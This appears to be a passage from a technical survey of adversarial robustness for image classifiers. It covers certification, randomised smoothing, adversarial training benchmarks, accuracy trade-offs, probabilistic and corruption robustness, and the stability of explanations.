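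Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept a defence into *RobustBench* only if its model generally has non-zero gradients, always gives the same output for the same input, and runs no optimisation loop when it makes a prediction. They argue that defences that break these rules often just hinder gradient-based attacks. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence, and try to list the best known robust accuracy of each model.

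A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the set changes the prediction, or a statistical guarantee of this with a stated confidence. The share of test inputs with a certificate is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, while the share that survive an attack is an upper bound. If a classifier has certificates for 50% of test inputs and survives an attack on 60%, its true worst-case accuracy is between 50% and 60%.

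One way to certify a network is to track the range of values that each unit can take. If a feature x can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the calculation continues layer by layer to the output. If the true label's score stays above all other scores throughout these ranges, no allowed perturbation can cause an error. The ranges tend to become too wide because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units both equal x, their difference is always 0, but range arithmetic gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. A failed certificate therefore does not prove that an adversarial example exists.

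Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), avoids tracking units altogether. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the base classifier's most common answer. If the base classifier gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

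R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The proof shows that, for a given p, the least stable base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the input. Moving the input a distance r towards this boundary lowers the probability of the answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The probability falls no faster with any other base classifier.

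The method derives a guarantee about the worst perturbation from an average over random ones. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier, and each certificate requires many runs of the network.

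Gaussian noise also suits the Euclidean norm better than the max norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each one by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. A smoothed classifier would need a certified radius of at least 1.74 to cover the usual max-norm ball. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of images against perturbations of Euclidean length below 0.5.

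### Robust accuracy since 2017

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 95.2% on unperturbed images and 3.5% under attack. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unperturbed digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack, with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

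Madry et al. found that robustness requires larger networks than ordinary accuracy does. A robust classifier must give one label to the whole ball around each training input instead of to a single point, which requires a more complicated decision boundary. Very small MNIST networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. On CIFAR-10, a network with layers a tenth as wide as the larger model's reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under the 20-step PGD attack.

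The CIFAR-10 result has held up fairly well. In the late-2020 RobustBench table, Mądry and colleagues' method has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the figure they reported. At least for this network, the conjecture that other attacks would not do much better than PGD was close to correct.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had reached 65.87% by late 2020. Croce and colleagues' more recent tables have these models in first place:

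| Data set | Max-norm radius ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Progress on the leaderboard appears to have stalled since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same CIFAR-10 model first, and Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Bunzel lists a different CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, at 75.28% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues list MeanSparse at 73.10%, probably because an adaptive attack found errors that AutoAttack had missed. Even a score under a strong standard attack can overstate robustness by about two percentage points.

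The model in first place on CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificially generated images and fitted a formula for the adversarial loss,

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The constants B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. Even with perfect artificial images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

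Part of that ceiling comes from the test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model and estimated that about 10% no longer fit their original labels. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one altered photograph of a horse. A classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would score only about 90%. The perturbation set for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 therefore contains some changes that alter what an image shows.

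### The loss of clean accuracy

Robust models usually make more errors on unperturbed images. Bunzel measured the gap for 184 models from RobustBench by comparing each model's clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained model of the same or a related architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the max norm, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For a weaker attack on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the gap was 3.5 points.

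These averages are rough because the baseline accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, and about half of the comparisons use a related architecture when the exact one had no published figure. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrinks to 14 points for the ten models with an exact match. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models also rose from about 87% for those published in 2019 to 91% for those from 2024.

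Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), constructed a problem in which no training method can avoid the loss of accuracy. As Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues describe it in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2022), the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and otherwise equals −y. Each of many weak features equals ηy, where η is small, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

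Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can change the mean to −0.03y, which reduces the accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack. Its clean accuracy is almost five points lower because it doesn't use the weak features, which the attacker can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with near-perfect clean accuracy in this problem has low robust accuracy, so the conflict would remain even with unlimited data and computing power.

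Dobriban and colleagues found that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the data. They derived the optimal classifier for each kind of accuracy when the classes have Gaussian distributions. For two classes with the same spread and an attacker whose perturbations are bounded in Euclidean norm, one classifier is optimal for both kinds of accuracy if the classes are equally common, but no classifier is optimal for both if one class is more common than the other.

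A one-dimensional case shows why. Let the two classes have means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1, and let an attacker move any input by up to 0.5. For a threshold classifier, the attack has the same effect as moving the means to +0.5 and −0.5. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is 0 with or without the attacker. If 90% of inputs belong to the +1 class, the best threshold without an attacker is −1.10. With the attacker, the classes overlap more, so the optimal classifier relies more on class frequencies and moves the threshold to −2.20.

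| Threshold | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| −2.20 | 8.9% | 9.9% |

Unequal class sizes cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10, because its ten classes are equally common. A classifier could in principle avoid the trade-off if any two inputs from different classes were more than 2ε apart, since it could then label every ball correctly and make no errors on the original inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues' altered images suggest that some CIFAR-10 classes are closer than this at ε = 8/255. But only about a tenth of the test images are involved, so much of the remaining gap may come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training.

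Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned the trade-off into a setting that the trainer can adjust. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), they split robust error into ordinary errors and boundary errors, which are inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that have a differently labelled point within the perturbation set. Their training method, TRADES, minimises

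loss on x + β · (largest difference, over δ in S, between the predictions on x and on x + δ).

The first term rewards clean accuracy and the second rewards consistent predictions within the ball. A larger β shifts the balance towards robustness. In the late-2020 table, the TRADES model had about two points lower clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' method with the same architecture (84.92% against 87.14%), but nine points higher robust accuracy (53.08% against 44.04%). Bartoldson and colleagues trained their leading model with the TRADES loss and β = 5.

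### Overfitting and compute

Rice, Wong and Kolter, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the adversarial loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images, an effect called robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers, by contrast, can usually train until they fit the training set almost perfectly without getting worse on the test set.

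Rice and colleagues' remedy was to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. They reported that early stopping alone let plain PGD training match nearly all the improvements that later methods had claimed. RobustBench's figures are consistent with this. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, slightly above that of the TRADES model, although the early-stopped model's layers are twice as wide.

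More training data is another remedy, but generating and using it takes a great deal of computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial images, whereas the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 real ones. Each training step also takes more computation, because every PGD step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

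The whole run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ operations with the methods of the time, roughly a billion times as many. They concluded that further progress would have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

### Perturbations outside the set

The objective offers no protection against perturbations outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply when the attack went slightly beyond that radius. They found that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which completely removes small changes to dark pixels. Such a defence can fail abruptly when a perturbation is large enough to push pixels over the threshold.

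Training against max-norm perturbations can make a classifier worse at handling other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinarily trained model labelled 74.4% correctly, and three adversarially trained ones labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog changes large areas of an image by far more than 8/255, so it lies well outside the perturbation set. Croce and colleagues also report that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruption types in the same benchmark, but a user who expects fog would still have to test for it separately.

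### Realistic attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned whether the norm ball describes any real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), they argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. An attacker rarely needs a change to be invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign or knock it over.

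An attacker who can choose any input can also look for unaltered inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Adversarial training can make these errors easier to find, because it can make them more common. Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered test images, so an attacker trying them at random would need about 21 attempts on average to find an error. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7%, which would reduce the average to about 8.

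Defenders of the norm ball reply that it is a minimal test. An attacker who is allowed to change an image visibly can usually also change it invisibly, so a classifier that fails inside a small ball also fails against this stronger attacker. Mądry and colleagues describe robustness to such well-defined attackers as a stepping stone, and Bartoldson and colleagues worry about larger models because nobody has solved the problem even on a data set as simple as CIFAR-10. The argument does not apply to attackers who cannot control individual pixels, such as someone who puts a sticker on a sign that a camera will capture from many angles. These attackers may be unable to produce the worst perturbation in the ball.

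The reply is a stronger argument for testing than for training. A test takes few resources, and failing it reveals a real flaw, even if an attacker would exploit a different one. Training on the worst case in the ball lowers clean accuracy and takes more computing power on every task, so it is worthwhile only if the perturbations the classifier will meet resemble those in the ball. The test is also minimal only if people can pass it, and at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 they appear to fail on about one image in ten.

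## Average-case and probabilistic robustness of classifiers

Nobody chooses the noise in a camera's sensor, so a classifier that only has to cope with noise may practically never meet the worst perturbation in the ball. Average-case criteria therefore weight each perturbation by its probability under a distribution ω. For an input x with label y, the average-case loss is

E[L(x + δ, y)], with δ drawn at random from ω,

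and the probabilistic robustness is

P[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn at random from ω,

where f gives the classifier's label. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, use a variant that compares f(x + δ) with the classifier's own prediction on x instead of the true label. Under their definition, a classifier can be perfectly robust around an image that it mislabels.

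Any choice of ω is an assumption about the noise. Most researchers use Gaussian or uniform noise, but *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes these choices as merely illustrative. Real noise can depend on the image. For example, it may be stronger in dark regions, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves.

Drawing perturbations uniformly from a high-dimensional Euclidean ball almost never produces a small one, even though the choice of distribution looks neutral. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and in a ball of that dimension, all but about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. Practically every draw therefore has nearly the maximum length.

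### Random directions in high dimension

The worst case and the average case differ most when the input has many features. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 input features and a weight vector w of Euclidean length 1, so that the margin of a correctly labelled input is its distance from the decision boundary. Suppose also that this margin is 0.1 and every perturbation has length 0.5.

The worst perturbation points straight at the boundary. It lowers the margin by 0.5, five times more than it takes to change the label.

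A random perturbation 0.5u, where u is a random vector of length 1, changes the margin by 0.5 times w·u. Because all directions are equally likely, w·u has the same distribution as any single coordinate of u. The squares of the 3,072 coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/3,072, and a typical coordinate has size 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The typical change in the margin is therefore 0.009. An error requires a change 11 times as large, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁸.

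As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, a perturbation in a random direction shifts the score by only about 1/√d times as much as a worst-case perturbation of the same length, where d is the number of inputs. In the example, an attacker can cause an error with a perturbation of length 0.1, while random perturbations would need a length of about 2.4 to cause errors 1% of the time.

The max norm gives a similar result. Giraudon and colleagues consider noise that shifts every feature independently and uniformly by up to ε. They prove that a linear classifier with two labels then errs with probability at most

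exp(−r²/2ε²),

where r is the Euclidean distance to the boundary. With r = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the bound is 0.6%, whatever the number of features. If the 3,072 weights all have the same magnitude, an attacker with the same ε can shift the score by 1.74, which is 17 times the margin.

### Curved boundaries and semi-random noise

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so the √d rule can fail for them. If the region with the correct label were a small ball centred on x, for example, a random perturbation would need to be no larger than an adversarial one to change the label.

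In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the rule still holds approximately if the boundary is flat enough. To measure curvature, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and stays on one side of it. The curvature is one divided by the smallest radius of these balls, over both sides and all points of the boundary. A flat boundary has zero curvature because the balls can be arbitrarily large.

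Their result also covers what they call semi-random noise, where an attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. That perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the whole space. The attacker is limited to a single random line when m = 1 and is unrestricted when m = d.

If the input has 3,072 dimensions and the boundary is at distance 0.1, an attacker confined to a random line needs a perturbation of about 5.5. An attacker who can use a random 1% of the dimensions needs only about 1.0. Fawzi and colleagues point out that ten times the worst-case distance may still be imperceptible in an image. A classifier can therefore withstand completely random noise but fail under noise that is mostly random and slightly adversarial.

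The theorem's flatness condition becomes stricter as m shrinks. When m is 1% of the input dimension, the touching balls need a radius at least about 500 times the distance from x to the boundary. When m = 1 and the input has 3,072 dimensions, the factor is above 15,000.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four combinations of network and data set, with 1,000 images for each. When m was 1% of d, the average perturbation was 4% to 10% longer than the rule predicts. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead of measuring curvature directly, because curvature is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries looked almost flat except where the regions of several labels meet. The evidence is therefore good for semi-random noise but less direct for a single random line.

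They also restricted an attacker to adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and rescaled at random. A combination of these words changed the label, although the altered photograph was indistinguishable from the original.

### Sampling and rare errors

A simple way to estimate the probability of error p is to draw N perturbations, run the classifier on each and compute the fraction it gets wrong. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), which does not depend on the number of features. If p is around 10%, about 3,500 draws are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

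Rare errors require far more draws. To estimate a p of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of its value, a tester needs about 100 million draws. With 100,000 draws, the tester will most likely see no errors, and could then conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N, or 0.003%.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduced this cost with adaptive multilevel splitting. The idea is to break one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. For each perturbed input, they compute a violation score s, the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. The prediction changes when s reaches 0. In their main experiment, the procedure ran as follows:

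1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from the distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, and reject any step that would take s below the threshold or leave the perturbation set. The copies then spread out over the perturbations above the threshold.
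5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ever higher thresholds until the threshold reaches 0, and record the share of the last sample with s of at least 0.

The estimated probability of error is the product of the shares. If each of six rounds keeps 10% of its sample, and 30% of the last sample reaches 0, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as errors get rarer, so a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about twice as many rounds as one of 10⁻⁶, whereas plain sampling would need a million times as many draws.

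If no adversarial example exists, s never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop the method and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A positive estimate proves that adversarial examples exist, because the method has found some, but a reported zero is only a statistical finding.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 have counterexamples and 328 have none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the counterexamples to eight properties and took about three minutes per property, while a typical run of splitting took about three seconds.

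Larger networks take longer. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with about two million weights, one estimate for one image took five to fifteen minutes. At ten minutes per image, a test set of 10,000 images would take 69 days on the same hardware.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists fifteen papers on estimation published since 2019. Some use gradients to speed up the random steps, others derive bounds by following the noise through the layers, and one applies splitting to explanations.

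### Estimates from a linear approximation

Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by treating the classifier as linear near the input. For a linear classifier with two labels and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every feature, the probability of keeping the label is exactly

Φ(margin / (σ‖w‖)).

With a margin of 0.1, weights of length 1 and σ = 0.05, this is Φ(2), or 97.7%.

With more than two labels, the predicted label has a separate margin over each of the others, and noise can push an input across several boundaries at once. Suppose there are two rival labels, and noise crosses each boundary with probability 2.28%. The total probability of error is 4.5% if the two boundaries are perpendicular, but 2.28% if they coincide, in which case adding the two probabilities would count every error twice. Han and colleagues account for the overlap with a multivariate normal distribution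 that incorporates the angles between the boundaries.

Two estimators approximate a neural network in different ways. The Taylor estimator uses the margins and their gradients at the input x. The MMSE estimator averages the margins and gradients over a few noisy copies of x, as SmoothGrad does for explanations, and remains accurate for somewhat larger noise. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, plain sampling with 10,000 draws per image took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while the Taylor estimator took two seconds and the MMSE estimator took six.

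This speed makes it practical to compare robustness across images and classes. The CIFAR-10 network was more robust for frogs than for airplanes. The least robust images tended to show objects in neutral colours against a similar background. The network's confidence was a poor substitute for these estimates, partly because it does not depend on σ.

The estimators are less suitable for rare errors. Han and colleagues judged the estimators' accuracy against plain sampling with 10,000 draws, which is too few to check probabilities much below one in 10,000. An error probability of one in a million also depends on perturbations that move the input almost five standard deviations towards the boundary, where a linear approximation is least reliable. Multilevel splitting is slower but doesn't rely on that approximation.

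### Risk in operation

Probabilistic robustness can distinguish between classifiers that all fail a worst-case test. Han and colleagues describe two inputs, one surrounded by a region where 99% of points are labeled correctly and another where only 1% are. Both have adversarial examples, so both fail a worst-case test at that radius, but the second is misclassified under almost any random perturbation.

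Webb and colleagues used the graded measure to track a network as it trained on MNIST with a method that certifies robustness to max-norm perturbations of up to 0.1. The probability of error at radius 0.2 fell as training progressed, but at 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method ran out of memory at these two larger radii, so it could not be used for this comparison.

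However, worst-case robustness also has a graded measure, the distance r to the nearest error. For a linear classifier with two labels, r ranks inputs in the same order as the probability Φ(r/σ). The probability adds information when the boundary is curved or when several other labels lie nearby, because r depends only on the nearest error.

The stronger argument for a probability is that engineers can use it to assess risk. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to make such a network perfect, or to prove that a network of that size is perfect, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell. Zhao relates the probability to two measures that safety engineers already use, failures per hour for systems that run continuously and failures per demand for systems that act only when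 triggered.

A classifier that errs on one image in a million and processes ten images a second makes an error about every 28 hours. The method is less precise than this figure suggests. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so errors will come in clusters, and a car may safely ignore a single wrong frame. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, and considers it an open problem how to rigorously convert the classifier's robustness into the system's risk.

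### Noise errors and adversarial examples

The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs would pass any feasible sampling test, although an attacker can fool it with a perturbation only a fifth of the allowed length. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, because the adversarial examples may be rarer than the chosen minimum probability. They may even have probability zero, for example if they all lie on a surface with no volume.

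Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two kinds of error are nevertheless closely linked. For a linear classifier with error rate μ under Gaussian noise, the nearest error lies at distance

−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23, while a typical noise vector in 3,072 dimensions has length 5.5. So if 1% of these random perturbations cause errors, an adversarial perturbation less than a twentieth as long must exist.

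Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave in the same way. They measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate around each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as one would expect from the errors in noise, and explaining them doesn't require any unusual feature of the boundary.

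They also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. If the error rate in noise is μ and below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and a flat boundary attains this maximum. At σ = 0.1, half of the noisy images can be at least 0.5 away from any error only if the error rate in noise is below about 3 in 10 million. An error rate of 0.1% limits the median distance to 0.31, even though that rate may look excellent in a noise test.

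The theorem is about distances from noisy images, whereas an attacker usually starts from a clean one. For clean images, only the experiments support the link. The inequality also implies that errors in noise mean there are adversarial examples nearby, but a low error rate in noise does not rule them out, since a curved boundary can come much closer to an image than a flat one with the same error rate.

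Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to the link between adversarial robustness and robustness to noise. Ford and colleagues found that it resisted small adversarial perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no more robust to noise. They attribute this to its decision boundary being far from linear.

Noise tests can still help expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only obstructed gradient-based attacks, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test takes much less computation than a thorough attack, so it is a useful first check. A defence that fails is suspect but may still work, because a defence can protect against small perturbations without helping in noise, as the MNIST network shows.

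### Unknown noise

Even without an attacker, the estimated probability can be too optimistic if the assumed distribution is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore take the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of plausible distributions. This value is at least the worst-case robustness and at most the probabilistic robustness under any distribution in the set.

In the earlier example, one of 1,000 perturbations causes an error. If all are equally likely, the probabilistic robustness is 99.9%. If real noise could make any perturbation up to five times as likely as that, the lowest possible robustness is 99.5%. If every distribution is allowed, one of them always produces the bad perturbation, so the lowest possible robustness is 0%, as under the worst-case criterion.

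Wang and colleagues model the noise as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several normal distributions. They search for the least favourable distribution by adjusting the mixture's weights, centres and spreads to make errors as likely as possible. In one version, a small network sets these parameters separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, classifiers were less robust to this noise than to noise from the usual fixed distributions.

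This search has the same weakness as PGD, since it may miss a worse distribution. The user also has to decide which distributions are plausible. A narrow set may leave out the real noise, and a very wide set brings back the worst case the user wanted to avoid.

### Common corruptions

Another response to unknown noise is to test the classifier on inputs corrupted in many realistic ways. Speech recognition researchers had long tested their systems with street noise and background chatter. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a comparable test for images, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

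ImageNet-C measures a different average from probabilistic robustness. Its corruptions are often plainly visible and far outside any small norm ball. It also averages over both images and corruptions, so it does not estimate an error probability for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions because they want to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen.

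A classifier's mean corruption error is the average of 15 ratios, one for each corruption. Each ratio is the sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7%, and its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%.

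Much of this improvement came from better accuracy on clean images. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to 80% and a newer network's from 24% to 61%. The newer network's corruption error is 61/80, or 76%, but its error rate rose by 37 points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score based on the increase in error rate, and they found almost no progress on it from AlexNet to ResNet.

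Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or changes in some other small way. It measures how often the predicted label changes along a sequence, so it requires no true labels.

A good average over corruptions can hide serious failures, such as the errors that Croce and colleagues' adversarially trained networks made on foggy images. Similarly, Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right 55.3% of the time under the most severe change in contrast, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

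Small details of the test can also matter. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy images and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It labelled 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published files. Those files contain the same kind of noise but were then JPEG-compressed, which makes a difference people can hardly see.

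The choice of corruptions also affects the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with weights that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their benchmark weights all 15 types equally. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds that some corruptions overlap, meaning that networks robust to one tend to be robust to the other. Three of the 15 types are random noise. A training method that raises accuracy by 30 points on these three and changes nothing else would raise average accuracy by six points, but it would barely help a user whose camera produces blur and almost no noise.

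## Measuring the largest change in an explanation

The worst-case loss has a close counterpart for explanations. Let φ(x) be the scores that an attribution method gives to the features of an input x. The largest change in the explanation over the perturbation set S is

max over δ in S of D(φ(x + δ), φ(x)),

where D is a distance between two lists of scores.

The largest change in an explanation depends on both the classifier and the attribution method. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same at every input, so its largest change is zero. The same method can give very different attributions for neighbouring inputs to a neural network.

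### Rates and distances

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how fast an explanation changes. For each input they looked for the nearby point with the largest ratio

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where both lengths are Euclidean. The maximum of this ratio is the explanation's local Lipschitz constant. If a perturbation of length 0.02 changes the scores by 0.3, the constant is at least 15. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept the measure local because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations.

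Some data, such as the type of a criminal charge, are categorical and have no small perturbations. For these data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over the test examples within a fixed distance of x. Checking every such example gives this maximum exactly, but it does not account for inputs outside the test set.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest distance ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over all perturbations δ of size at most r, without dividing by the size of δ. If both criteria use the same norm for δ, the max-sensitivity is at most r times the local Lipschitz constant. With a constant of 15 and r = 0.1, the explanation can move by at most 1.5. A small max-sensitivity does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change in the scores over a much smaller distance still gives a large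 ratio.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines max sensitivity and average sensitivity over the same neighbourhood, which contains the data points z within distance r of x for which the classifier makes the same prediction as for x. Max sensitivity is the largest distance between the explanations φ(z) and φ(x), and average sensitivity is the mean distance between them under a distribution centred on x.

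The other two definitions do not formally require the prediction to stay the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say only informally that changes to the input should be too subtle to affect the prediction much. Even requiring the same label is a loose condition, since the label's probability could fall from 99% to 51%, and a good explanation might well change with it. A stricter test would hold all the class probabilities nearly constant.

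Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the local Lipschitz constant by ten, so Yeh et al. and Bhatt et al. rescale each explanation to length 1 before comparing it with another. The Euclidean distance between two rescaled explanations is at most 2, and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Rescaling also hides changes in overall strength, because scores of (1, 1) and (2, 2) become identical.

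The maximum and the average can rank two methods differently. Sarpong and Commey's function f = x₁x₂ is again an example, at the input (1, 1), with all perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1 and no rescaling. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), so it changes by exactly 0.1 in every direction. Integrated Gradients with reference (0, 0) gives each feature half of the product x₁x₂. If both features rise by 0.071, these scores change by 0.104. If one rises and the other falls by 0.071, the product hardly changes, and the scores change by only 0.004. The average change over all directions is about 0.064, so Integrated Gradients is less stable than the gradient in the worst case but more stable on average.

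### Jumps in the gradient

The choice between a rate and a distance matters most for the gradients of ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant inside each linear region and can jump at the border between regions.

Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features, a and b, with jumps of this kind. Near the point (20, 12), it equals a − 4 where a − b is greater than 8, and b + 4 where a − b is less than 8. The output is 16 at (20, 11.9) and 16.1 at (20, 12.1). The gradient switches from (1, 0) at the first point to (0, 1) at the second, so the explanation attributes the output entirely to a at the first and entirely to b at the second. The distance between the two explanations is 1.41.

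The local Lipschitz constant depends on how close the input is to the border. The point (20, 11.9) is 0.071 from the border, so the ratio can reach 1.41/0.071, or 20. The ratio can reach 200 at (20, 11.99) and 2,000 at (20, 11.999), and no finite number bounds it for all inputs. The max-sensitivity for r = 0.1 is 1.41 at all three points.

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, each with a single gradient, so the max-sensitivity of its gradient is always finite. Yeh and colleagues count this as an advantage of their measure. But max-sensitivity can change abruptly with the radius. At (20, 11.9) it is 1.41 for r = 0.1 and zero for r = 0.05, because the smaller ball does not reach the border.

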